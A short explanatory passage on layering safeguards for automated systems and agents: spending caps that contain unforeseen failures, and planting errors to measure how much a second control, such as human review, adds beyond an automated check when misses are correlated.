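A spending cap can limit the damage from an unforeseen failure, even one that nobody understands, because it works whatever the cause. A person may notice a problem that no rule covers, as Petrov did, but a company can't rely on this. It therefore makes sense to set limits that let the system survive even if nobody notices the failure for a while.

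Before paying for a second control, a company can plant errors to measure how many it would catch that the first control misses. Suppose an automated check catches 90% of the planted errors and human reviewers catch 50%. If the two miss errors independently, together they catch 95%. But if the reviewers catch only 10% of the errors that the check misses, together they catch 91%. The company could then give the reviewers different evidence, such as a report of each action's effects, or have them review totals for the whole group of agents, which the check doesn't examine.
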